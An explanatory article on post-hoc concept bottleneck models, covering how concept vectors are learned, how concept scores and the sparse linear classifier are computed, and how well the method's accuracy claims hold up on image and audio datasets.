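# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models and the gap between concept explanations and decision boundaries

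## Background: embeddings, decision boundaries and concept bottlenecks

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model is a classifier that bases its output on named features and is built on top of an already trained neural network. The builder leaves the network unchanged, uses its internal numbers to measure how strongly an input shows each feature on a list ("striped chest", "red wing"), and trains a small new classifier on the measurements. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on photographs and medical images. The method is practical because it works with almost any trained network without retraining it. It is harder to determine whether the named features explain what the original network was doing, and stating that question precisely requires some geometry.

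### From picture to embedding to class

An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a class. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The backbone is the part of the stack up to the layer whose output one wants to reuse, and the embedding is that output. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the backbone usually runs to the second-to-last layer and the embedding has 2,048 entries, so each image corresponds to a point in a 2,048-dimensional space.

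The rest of the network is the head, the final classifier. It can be very simple because the backbone has already done the difficult processing. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a lion shown as a picture and as a page of hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but a person could quickly recognise the lion only from the picture. A layer cannot add information about the input photograph that the previous layer lacked, but it can put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and training pushes the last layer towards that form.

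A linear head keeps a list of weights and one constant for each class. Write h for the embedding, and w₁ and b₁ for the weights and the constant of class 1. The score of class 1 is then the weighted sum w₁ · h + b₁: multiply each entry of the embedding by its weight, add up the products, add the constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the class with the highest score wins. Classes 1 and 2 tie wherever

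(w₁ − w₂) · h + (b₁ − b₂) = 0.

That equation defines the decision boundary between the two classes. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane, the equivalent flat surface, in 2,048. The vector w₁ − w₂ is perpendicular to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding has only two entries, p and q, and the head has to tell two sparrow species apart. Savannah sparrow gets the score 2p − q, and Le Conte's sparrow gets p + q − 1. The difference between the scores is p − 2q + 1, so the decision boundary is the line p − 2q + 1 = 0. A photograph at p = 3, q = 1 lies on the Savannah side, and one at p = 1, q = 2 lies on the Le Conte's side. Moving a point in the direction (1, −2) changes the difference fastest. Adding (2, 1) to a point raises both scores by three, so the predicted species stays the same.

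With more than two classes, every pair has such a boundary, but only the part where both classes score higher than all the others affects the prediction. Each boundary is flat in embedding space but can take almost any shape in pixel space, because the backbone is nonlinear.

### The concept bottleneck model

A person can learn very little from the weights of an ordinary head, because the entries of an embedding have no names. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed training a network to compute named concepts before it predicts the class. Their model has the form f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to a set of concept values and f maps those values to the class. They call the concept values a bottleneck because all the information f gets about the image passes through them. Researchers had already built face and animal recognisers this way around 2009, but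 ordinary neural networks then overtook them in accuracy.

One of the two applications was identifying bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues adapted a large image network, g, to predict the attributes, and used a single linear layer, f, to predict the species from them. Each species therefore has 112 weights, one for each named attribute. They compared three ways of training the two parts: training g on the concept labels and f on the true concepts, separately; training g first and then f on g's predictions; and training both at once, with a setting that controls the weight given to concept accuracy relative to species accuracy. Training both at once can change how the model represents a concept in order to improve species prediction.

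The design is meant to provide a readable explanation, showing which attributes were present and how much each counts toward the predicted species, and a way to correct predictions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give the example of a bird whose striped chest the model fails to detect, which leads it to predict the wrong species. When a user switches "striped chest" on, f recomputes the prediction and gets the species right. Changing one concept value for one input in this way is called an intervention. In their other application, grading arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded. The root mean square error fell from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

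Those corrections came from stored labels, and real users do less well. Bogani and colleagues ran two studies with 705 participants. In the bird study, people working alone classified 73% of photographs correctly, people who saw only the model's label 79%, and people who could also see and change the concepts 83%. The gap between the last two groups was not statistically significant. It became barely significant when the researchers excluded the third of participants who never interacted with a concept, but that comparison favours people who were already keen. In the other study, on fraudulent emails, overall accuracy was no better with concepts than with the label alone. The promised benefit therefore depends on a task people find difficult, concepts they can readily check, and some willingness to check them.

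The biggest drawback of training g this way is that somebody must record which concepts each training image shows. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) note in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models, that such fully annotated data rarely exist in practice. In the bird data, a single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, and workers disagreed about similar colours, such as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were. Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird photographed from behind can then still carry the label "striped breast", even though its breast isn't visible.

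Adding the bottleneck often reduces accuracy somewhat too. On the birds, Koh and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of test photographs, the jointly trained bottleneck model 19.9%, and the two other bottleneck models about 24%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. The difference probably has to do with the concepts, because radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts directly when they assign the grade.

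More recent figures fit that reading. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard concept bottleneck model with an ordinary ResNet-50 on three datasets. The bottleneck model's accuracy was 70% against 73% on CUB, 71% against 77% on PartImageNet (objects with labelled parts), and 80% against 89% on Pascal-Part, a similar collection. PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true yes-or-no value of every concept was only about 12% accurate. The bottleneck model could reach 71% because it passes on graded scores instead of yes or no, and these scores carry information about the class beyond the presence of the 40 parts. Researchers call this leakage. Relying strictly on the concept list would have lowered accuracy on that dataset by some 65 percentage points, so the six-point gap between the two models does not measure how much the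 concepts can explain.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

It takes less work to look for concepts in a network that wasn't trained to represent them. The basic tool is the linear probe, a separate linear classifier trained to predict something from a finished network's embeddings. Alain and Bengio, who proposed probes as a general tool, compare them to thermometers because they take readings inside a network without influencing it. When they fitted probes to successive layers of ResNet-50, the error in predicting the image's class fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers.

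A probe can predict the classes the network was trained on or something else, such as whether a photograph shows stripes. Its success shows that the layer contains this information in a form a linear classifier can use, but not that later layers use it or that the network learned it. For example, in a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

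Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used the same method to find a direction for a concept. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their embeddings. This classifier also has a flat boundary, and the vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. An embedding that lies further along the CAV counts as more striped. The analyst does not have to retrain the network or label its training images, and some of the experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

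The procedure is easy to run, but it also produces a meaningless vector when given two sets of random photographs. Kim and colleagues guard against this by fitting the vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and keeping the concept only if its measured effect on the class stays consistent. Even with a real concept, the vector may not capture what was intended. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest. The vector had picked up what tends to appear in such photographs, including suits and ties.

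The boundary behind a concept activation vector separates images with the concept from images without it, and nothing in the procedure makes it line up with the boundary between two classes. In the toy sparrow example, if the photographs with water in the background were exactly those where 2p + q is greater than 4, a probe for "water" would always be right, and its concept vector would be (2, 1). But moving a photograph in that direction raises both species' scores equally, so the head would never change its choice of species, however far the photograph moved. If the concept vector were (1, −2) instead, every step along it would change the difference between the two scores. Both concepts would be equally easy to detect, so the probe's accuracy would not show whether moving along the concept vector could change the head's choice.

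Whether moving an embedding along the concept vector v favors class 1 or class 2 depends on the angle between v and the class vector w₁ − w₂. Computing that angle requires the head's weights. After finding v, Kim and colleagues compute how fast a class score changes as the embedding moves slightly along v, and report the share of images in the class for which the score rises. With a linear head, the rate for class 1 is w₁ · v, the same for every image. This calculation uses the original network's weights, whereas finding v uses only its embeddings.

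### Building concepts in, or adding them afterwards

Kim and colleagues describe two routes to interpretability. One is to use only models that are interpretable by design, and the other is to process a finished model to gain insight into it. The first can take substantial resources for anyone who already has a network that works well. The second requires showing that the explanation correctly reflects the model's internal workings. Concept bottleneck models follow the first route. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) follow the second, and Knab and colleagues note that they place no constraint on a model's architecture or training.

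Post-hoc concept bottleneck models freeze a backbone, compute concept scores from its embeddings, and train a new classifier on the scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose this to address two drawbacks of the original design, the need for concept labels and the loss of accuracy. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept examples can come from another dataset. Alternatively, a model trained on images and text can supply the labels. The loss of accuracy has been harder to fix. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) still list the gap between concept bottleneck models and a linear probe on the same backbone among the field's main difficulties.

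The two routes are more similar than their names suggest. The model in the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues consisted of a frozen network, six linear classifiers for the concepts and a simple linear classifier for the species, which is very nearly the post-hoc arrangement. This was not a problem for their purpose, because participants were working with the new classifier, and its output did depend on the six concepts they saw.

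The link between concepts and decisions matters more when someone wants to understand the original network. In Koh and colleagues' model, the species score is computed only from the concept values, so changing a concept value can change the predicted species. A network trained in the ordinary way has no such constraint. Its head uses the whole embedding, and its decision boundaries were set before anyone chose the concepts, so its architecture does not guarantee that concepts added afterwards are connected to its decisions.

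## How a post-hoc concept bottleneck is built

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tie a model's output to concepts by replacing its classifier. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* summarizes the method in three steps: remove the classifier, add a layer that projects the embedding onto the concepts, and train a new classifier. Because the new classifier receives only the concept scores, its output has to depend on them, as in Koh and colleagues' model.

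Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the resulting model a PCBM. Schmalwasser and colleagues use "PCBM" only for this model and "post-hoc CBM" for any model that adds a concept bottleneck to a frozen backbone. The distinction is useful because other post-hoc CBMs obtain their concept scores differently.

### The concept bank

The builder first chooses the concepts, then finds a way to detect them. Knab and colleagues treat these as separate design choices, which they call concept semantics and concept grounding. In a PCBM, a domain expert can list the concepts, or an algorithm can propose them from the data. Detecting them requires one concept vector per concept, with as many entries as the embedding. These vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix, form the concept bank.

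One way to get the vectors is to learn them from labelled images, much as Kim and colleagues did. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) had already built a bank like this for a different method in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. For "stripes", the builder takes 50 images with stripes and 50 without, then trains a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate their embeddings. The SVM finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, and the concept vector is again the perpendicular to that boundary.

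Since the 100 images can come from another dataset, Yuksekgonul and colleagues could reuse the bank of Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 everyday classes. The bank has 170 concepts from BRODEN, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, including objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). For HAM10000, a collection of close-up skin photographs to be classified as benign or malignant, they learned eight concepts from another dermatology dataset, Derm7pt. This took 800 yes-or-no labels, 100 per concept, and the HAM10000 images needed no concept labels. They took concept examples from the task's own training data only for the CUB birds.

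A hundred images is very few for a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a space with at least 99 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 100 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. The SVM could therefore separate the 100 images perfectly even if someone had shuffled the labels, so its success on them is not evidence that it has found stripes. Many different boundaries also fit the examples equally well, and the fitting method determines which one is used. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that logistic regression, another common way of fitting concept vectors, has no finite solution in this situation unless a penalty limits the size of the weights.

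An SVM has a setting, usually written C, that trades the width of the gap against mistakes on the examples. The example commands in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' published code try five values of C between 0.001 and 10 for every bank. They set the number of samples to 100 for the birds and 50 for the other two banks, although the paper gives 50 pairs throughout. A concept vector therefore depends on several choices besides the concept's name.

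The other way to get the vectors is from text, without concept images. CLIP is a model with an image encoder and a text encoder that map into the same embedding space, so a picture and a phrase describing it end up close together. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the builder can pass the word "stripes" through the text encoder and use the output as the concept vector.

To find concept names for a task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class in ConceptNet, an open knowledge graph of everyday facts. They kept everything linked to the class by one of five relations: hasA (a cat has whiskers), isA (a dog is an animal), partOf (a bumper is part of a truck), HasProperty and MadeOf. This produced 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes in which the model had to recognise 20 kinds of object.

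This saves a lot of labelling, but it works only with a backbone that shares its embedding space with a text encoder. The bird and skin networks have no such encoder, so they need labelled concept images. CLIP must also represent the concept well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it does so for "red" and "thorns", but less reliably for specialised terms such as "blue whitish veil", a sign dermatologists look for in melanoma. When a concept vector is learned from labelled images, any bias in those images can end up in the vector.

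Some post-hoc CBMs get their concept labels from a model like CLIP instead of an annotator. A PCBM with text concepts uses the text encoder's output as the concept vector, so it needs no concept labels at any stage.

### From embedding to concept scores

With the bank in place, the model can turn any image into a list of concept scores. Write h for the image's embedding and cᵢ for the vector of concept i. The score is

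sᵢ = (h · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖²,

which is the inner product of the embedding and the concept vector, divided by the vector's squared length. Geometrically, one drops a perpendicular from the embedding onto the line through cᵢ and measures how far along the line it lands, with the length of cᵢ as the unit. A score of 1 means that it lands exactly at the tip of the concept vector.

In an invented example, embeddings have three entries, (z₁, z₂, z₃), and the concept vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "stripes" and (0, 2, 0) for "mane". An image with the embedding (1, 2, 2) has an inner product of 1 with "stripes", and dividing by that vector's squared length, 1, gives a score of 1. Its inner product with "mane" is 4 and the squared length is also 4, so that score is 1 too. In general, the stripes score is z₁ and the mane score is z₂/2, so z₃ affects neither.

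The scores are graded and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they are not probabilities. In the diagram Yuksekgonul and colleagues use to introduce the method, a picture of a zebra scores 0.8 on stripes, 1.2 on horse and −0.5 on hands. Zero does not mark the point where a concept stops being present, because the SVM's boundary between striped and unstriped images includes a constant, and the score formula uses only the vector. The new classifier can make up for the missing constant with its own, so predictions don't suffer, but a reader can't assume that a score of 0.3 means "slightly striped".

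Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe this step as projecting the embedding onto the subspace that the concept vectors span. The formula, however, projects the embedding onto each vector separately. The scores are therefore coordinates in that subspace, amounts of each concept that add up to the projected embedding, only if all the concept vectors are at right angles to one another. The "stripes" and "mane" vectors are, but if "horse" is added to the bank with the vector (0, 1, 1), it is not at right angles to "mane". An image whose embedding is (0, 2, 0), exactly one "mane" vector, has a mane score of 1. Its horse score is 2/2, also 1, because the "horse" vector points partly in the same direction. Adding one "mane" and one "horse" gives (0, 3, 1) instead of the original embedding, because the large z₂ has counted towards both concepts.

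Overlaps like this are likely in a real bank. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) explains that the usual methods fit each concept vector separately, so if two concepts often appear together in the example images, their vectors can point in similar directions. Text concepts can overlap because their meanings are related. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the five concepts with the largest weights for "apple" in COCO-Stuff are "apple tree", "fruit", "edible fruit", "citrus fruit" and "produce".

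To get true coordinates, one has to solve for all the concepts together, finding the combination of their vectors closest to the embedding. In the small example, this gives one "mane" and no "horse". *Concepts from Representations* (2026) builds a post-hoc CBM this way. It reconstructs the embedding as a sparse combination of concepts, which uses only a few of them, and trains a linear layer on the reconstruction. The PCBM's simpler formula keeps the same information as long as no concept vector is a combination of the others, because one can then calculate the coordinates from the separate scores. A linear classifier can therefore draw the same boundaries with either. But a single score has to be read differently from a coordinate, since a high "horse" score in a PCBM may come entirely from the mane.

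### Training the new classifier

The last step is to fit a classifier to the concept scores. Any interpretable classifier would work, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention decision trees, but they use a linear classifier in their experiments. It works like an ordinary linear head but takes the concept scores as input instead of the embedding, so it has one weight for each concept-class pair and one bias per class.

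Write s(x) for the concept scores of image x, y for its true class and g for the classifier. Training looks for the g that minimises

average of L(g(s(x)), y) + (λ / (N K)) · Ω(g), where Ω(g) = α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂².

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. For a zebra photograph, the loss is about 0.22 if the model gives "zebra" a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1. This first term averages the loss over the training images and rewards only accuracy.

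The second term penalizes large weights. N is the number of concepts and K is the number of classes, so dividing by their product, the total number of weights, makes the penalty an average per weight. With 527 text concepts and 100 classes, the CIFAR-100 model has 52,700 weights, too many for anyone to read. The skin model, with eight concepts and two classes, has at most 16.

The function Ω is the elastic-net penalty, which combines ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, with ‖w‖₂², the sum of their squares. The absolute-value part pushes every weight towards zero with the same force regardless of its size, so a concept that doesn't improve the predictions enough gets a weight of exactly zero. The squared part pushes in proportion to the weight, so it shrinks large weights but hardly moves small ones, and by itself it would rarely make a weight exactly zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues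 set α to 0.99 in all their experiments. At that setting, the squared part pushes as hard as the absolute-value part only when a weight reaches about 50, so the penalty works almost entirely by removing concepts.

λ sets how much all this counts against accuracy. They chose it separately for each dataset, using part of the training images as a validation set, and settled on 2 for the skin photographs and 0.01 for the birds. In the notes to their code, they call the choice tedious, say that "interpretable" is hard to define here, and suggest trying different settings and looking at the resulting weights. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which trains its last layer with nearly the same objective, adjusts λ until the classifier reaches a chosen level of sparsity. Either way, the same backbone and bank can produce a shorter or longer list of important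 concepts, depending on the λ or sparsity level chosen.

The penalty also makes the scale of the scores matter. If the "mane" vector in the small example had been (0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 2, 0), every mane score would double, half the weight would produce the same predictions, and the absolute-value part of the penalty for that concept would fall by half. Real SVMs return a longer vector when the gap between the two groups of examples is narrow. Dividing by the squared length then makes that concept's scores smaller, so it needs a larger weight and incurs a larger penalty. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) writes the projection as the product of bank and embedding, without the division, so longer vectors produce larger scores and incur a smaller penalty. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* avoids the problem by rescaling all its concept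 outputs to the same average and spread before fitting the classifier.

During this training only the classifier's weights and constants change. The table sets out where each part of the model comes from.

| Part | Source | In the final training |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Earlier training on its own task or data | Fixed |
| Concept vectors | Images with concept labels, or concept names and a text encoder | Fixed |
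| New classifier | Task images with their true class labels | Trained |
| Original head | Earlier training, where the network had a head for the task | Absent |

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write both the original and the post-hoc concept bottleneck as minimising a class loss plus a weighted concept loss. Koh and colleagues' joint training of the original gives the concept loss a positive weight and adjusts the concept layer and the classifier together. In the post-hoc model, the concept layer comes from a bank and the concept loss has zero weight, so the final training can't change the concept vectors to suit the classes or correct a bad one.

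The y in the objective is the true class from the dataset, not the output of the original head. If a photograph shows a wolf and the original network calls it a husky, the objective rewards the new classifier for answering "wolf". Replacing the true labels with the original network's answers would train the new classifier to imitate the network, including its mistakes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose instead to solve the task again from the concept scores. They had no original head to imitate for CIFAR, COCO-Stuff or a second skin dataset, where the "original model" in their comparisons is a linear probe they trained on the same frozen backbone.

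### The same classifier in embedding space

Since the scores are linear in the embedding and the classifier is linear in the scores, the two steps collapse into one. Suppose training gives the class "zebra" a weight of 1 on stripes and 4 on mane, with a constant of zero and no other concepts in the bank. The image with embedding (1, 2, 2) has scores 1 and 1, so its zebra score is 1 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 5. For an arbitrary embedding, the stripes score is z₁ and the mane score is z₂/2, so the zebra score is

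1 · z₁ + 4 · (z₂/2) = z₁ + 2z₂.

An ordinary linear head with the weights (1, 2, 0) would give the same answer. Any PCBM with a linear classifier is likewise equivalent to a linear head in embedding space, where the weights for each class are the sum, over all concepts, of the concept's weight for that class times cᵢ/‖cᵢ‖². Its decision boundaries are therefore flat surfaces in embedding space.

The bottleneck restricts which flat surfaces are available, because the weights in embedding space must be a weighted sum of the concept vectors. With only "stripes" and "mane" in the bank, training cannot produce a classifier that uses z₃, even if z₃ would help recognise zebras. The skin model is limited to combinations of eight directions. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the task and the bank.

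The example also shows that a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a more important concept. The weight on mane is four times the weight on stripes, but z₂ counts only twice as much as z₁ in embedding space. The other factor of two comes from the length of the "mane" vector, which makes the mane score change half as fast as z₂. Comparing two concepts fairly requires knowing both their weights and how much their scores vary from image to image.

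### What the user sees

The finished explanation is a short list of concepts for each class. For the skin-lesion model, Yuksekgonul and colleagues published the three largest weights for each of the two classes:

| Malignant | Weight | Benign | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue whitish veils | 0.459 | Regular streaks | 0.323 |
| Atypical pigment networks | 0.158 | Regular dots and globules | 0.151 |
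| Irregular streaks | 0.131 | Typical pigment networks | 0.091 |

A doctor can read this without knowing anything about embeddings. If the score for blue whitish veils rises by 1 and the other scores stay the same, the malignant score rises by 0.459. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that the pattern agrees with medical knowledge, in which irregular structures point towards melanoma and regular ones away from it. This is a good sign for the new classifier, because concept vectors that measured nothing relevant would be unlikely to separate regular and irregular features so cleanly.

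The weights are the same for every patient. Multiplying each weight by the image's score for that concept gives the concept's contribution to a single prediction. In the zebra example, stripes contribute 1 to the total of 5 and mane contributes 4. A lesion with invented scores of 2 for blue whitish veils and −1 for irregular streaks would get 0.918 from the veils and −0.131 from the streaks, so a concept from the malignant list can count against malignancy when its score is negative.

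The lists for other tasks are less tidy. With text concepts on CIFAR-100, the class "wolf" has a weight of 4.972 on "canine" and 3.641 on "long ears", and "rose" has 3.249 on "flower" and 2.214 on "thorns". These weights are about ten times those of the skin model, but that doesn't make the concepts more influential, because the two models have different score scales. Also, although λ is 2 for both, the objective divides it by the number of weights, so each weight in the much larger CIFAR-100 model carries a far smaller penalty. "Canine" and "flower" appear because ConceptNet's isA relation adds the broader category each class belongs to, but knowing that a wolf is a canine explains very little about how the model recognises one. A high weight on "canine" wouldn't help the model tell a wolf from a fox if "fox" had the same weight, because only differences between the classes' weights affect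 which class scores highest.

In COCO-Stuff, the lists include things found around an object. The five largest weights for "hair drier" are on "shower", "bathroom", "toiletry", "plumbing fixture" and "toilet", and "chimney" is among the top five for "clock". Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat these as evidence of biases in the training photographs, where certain things often appear together. A person who sees "toilet" under "hair drier" can spot such a bias and set that weight to zero. Other entries are just strange, such as "coaster brake", a bicycle part, which is among the top five for "cup". A list can only contain concepts from the bank, so a bias that nobody thought to include as a concept will not show up under its own name.

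Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect. They write that estimating this effect would require accounting for interactions between concepts, among other things, and leave it to future work. The overlap between concept vectors is enough to show the problem. If "horse", with the vector (0, 1, 1), goes back into the bank with a weight of −1 for zebra, the weight on mane is still 4, which suggests that one more unit of mane adds 4 to the zebra score. But moving the embedding by one "mane" vector also raises the horse score by 1, so the zebra score rises by only 3. Giving a real animal a bigger mane would change the photograph, and the embedding might not move along the "mane" vector at all, so we can't predict the classifier's output from the weights alone.

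## How far the method works with any trained network

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write in their abstract that they can "turn any neural network into a PCBM without sacrificing model performance". The full abstract amounts to four claims: the builder doesn't have to retrain the backbone, doesn't need concept labels for the task's images, can use any architecture, and loses little accuracy.

Two of these claims follow from how the method is built, since the backbone stays frozen and the method needs only an embedding from the network. The claim about concept labels also holds, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that a separate dataset with labelled concepts can be hard to get. Only experiments can settle the claim about accuracy.

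Those experiments covered much less than "any neural network". For the main results, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used three convolutional image networks: the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder, a smaller ResNet-18 trained on bird images, and an Inception network trained on skin photographs. Every task was image classification.

### Accuracy in the original experiments

The table gives their results with concept vectors learned from labelled images. For ISIC, the second skin dataset, they reused the HAM10000 network and its eight concepts.

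| Dataset | Concepts | Metric | Original | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 170 | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB | 112 | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 8 | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 8 | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

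Accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. Mean average precision measures how close to the top the model ranks the images that contain a given object, averaged over the 20 objects. A perfect ranking gives 1.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the PCBM's performance "comparable" to the original model's on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is fair for COCO-Stuff, CUB and HAM10000, where the drop is below 0.03, but hard to defend for CIFAR-10, where the share of misclassified images doubles from 11.2% to 22.3%. They also write that PCBMs match the original on both skin datasets, but on ISIC the PCBM scores 0.085 lower, losing about a quarter of the original's margin over guessing. The standard error over ten random seeds was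 0.012, so the ISIC gap is too large to be the result of unlucky seeds, although its exact size is uncertain because the test set has only 100 malignant lesions.

The phrase "without sacrificing model performance" fits PCBM-h much better, since it comes within 0.021 of the original model in every case. But this hybrid adds a second predictor that uses the whole embedding, so its output no longer depends on the concepts alone. The abstract's sentence combines the PCBM's concept-only explanation with PCBM-h's accuracy, as if one model had both.

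The size of the loss depends partly on how many directions in embedding space the task requires. A linear head for two classes needs only one, w₁ − w₂, so eight concept vectors can do well if some combination of them points roughly that way. A head for 100 classes can need up to 99 independent directions. The 170 BRODEN concepts outnumber these directions, but nobody chose them to distinguish CIFAR-100 classes such as maple and oak. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also suspect that the concept bank is too coarse for the CIFAR-100 classes.

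That can't fully explain the result on ISIC, which has two classes and uses the same concept bank as HAM10000. A likely reason the two datasets differ is that the network's training had already separated benign from malignant HAM10000 lesions in its embeddings, so many directions would distinguish them. On ISIC, the baseline is a new linear classifier that can use any direction in the embedding space, while the PCBM is still limited to combinations of eight concept directions.

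Replacing the labelled concepts with CLIP text concepts recovers roughly half of each loss. The PCBM's score rises to 0.833 on CIFAR-10, 0.600 on CIFAR-100 and 0.755 on COCO-Stuff. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that this almost recovers the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, though it is still 5.5 percentage points lower. PCBM-h with text concepts reaches 0.874, 0.691 and 0.769 on the same three datasets.

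It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better-chosen concepts, because the text banks are also larger. CLIP's ResNet-50 embeddings have 1,024 entries, so the 822 text concepts for COCO-Stuff, if their vectors are linearly independent, give the new classifier nearly as much freedom in placing its boundary as a linear probe has. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that adding even random vectors raises accuracy, so the gain isn't evidence that the text concepts mean what their names suggest.

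### What the saving in labels amounts to

CUB was the only dataset with enough concept labels to train an ordinary concept bottleneck model for comparison. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built this model on the same frozen ResNet-18 and 112 concepts as the PCBM, and trained its concept layer and linear classifier jointly. With every training photograph annotated, it reached an accuracy of 0.629, compared with 0.588 for the PCBM and 0.612 for the original network. They then reduced the number of annotations and found that it needed about 20 times as many as the PCBM to reach similar accuracy.

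At 50 pairs of images per concept, the PCBM's concept bank requires 11,200 labels, as many as it takes to annotate 100 photographs in full. Twenty times as many labels, 224,000, would cover 2,000 photographs. This is a large reduction in labeling, and most of it should carry over to other tasks where each image needs its own labels.

For the birds, though, the comparison somewhat favors the PCBM. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so an expert with a field guide could in principle label the whole dataset by filling in 112 concepts for each of 200 species. That is 22,400 entries, only twice the PCBM's number. Freezing the backbone also prevented the ordinary model from reshaping the embedding to fit the concepts, which is its main advantage. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model, which used a different network and trained all of it, classified about 80% of the birds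 correctly. A user with a weak backbone and plenty of labels may get better results by training a new model than by converting the old one.

### From images to sound

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the original experiments. They generally reproduced the results on accuracy and on working without labelled concepts, but not those on editing. They also tried the method on sound, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues had not done.

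Their backbone was AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP with an encoder for sound. They took concept names from the ontology of AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds, and from the two datasets they tested on. UrbanSound8K has recordings of 10 kinds of city noise, and ESC-50 has 50 classes of everyday sounds.

| Model | UrbanSound8K | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.613 | 0.670 |
| PCBM, text concepts | 0.558 | 0.280 |
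| PCBM-h, text concepts | 0.603 | 0.280 |
| PCBM, learned concepts | 0.411 | 0.400 |
| PCBM-h, learned concepts | 0.462 | 0.410 |

With text concepts, the PCBM keeps 91% of the original score on UrbanSound8K (city noise) but only 42% on ESC-50 (everyday sounds). With learned concepts, it keeps 67% and 60%, so the gap between the datasets nearly disappears, but both results are poor. Because the better type of concept depends on the dataset, it is hard to give a general rule for new material.

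A concept bank too coarse for 50 classes could explain the low PCBM scores on ESC-50, but not the PCBM-h scores. The second predictor in PCBM-h takes the whole embedding as input and should be able to make up for whatever the bank lacks, yet with text concepts it doesn't improve the scores. If the original classifier was linear in the same embeddings, PCBM-h could in principle reproduce it exactly, so the problem would be in the fitting rather than in missing information.

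The abstract of *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* concludes that PCBMs "may work" for audio, and these numbers support little more than that. *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations* (2025) later applied a related post-hoc method to CLAP, another model with a shared space for sound and text. The method turns each embedding into a short list of active concepts, and these lists matched or beat the original embeddings on the tasks tested. Concept representations can therefore work for sound, so the problem with ESC-50 probably lies in that particular combination of backbone, concept bank and training.

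### What "any" still requires

Building a PCBM requires access to the network's embeddings. A hospital that runs its own skin classifier can read them from an inner layer, but a customer who sends photographs to a company's server and gets back only a diagnosis can't.

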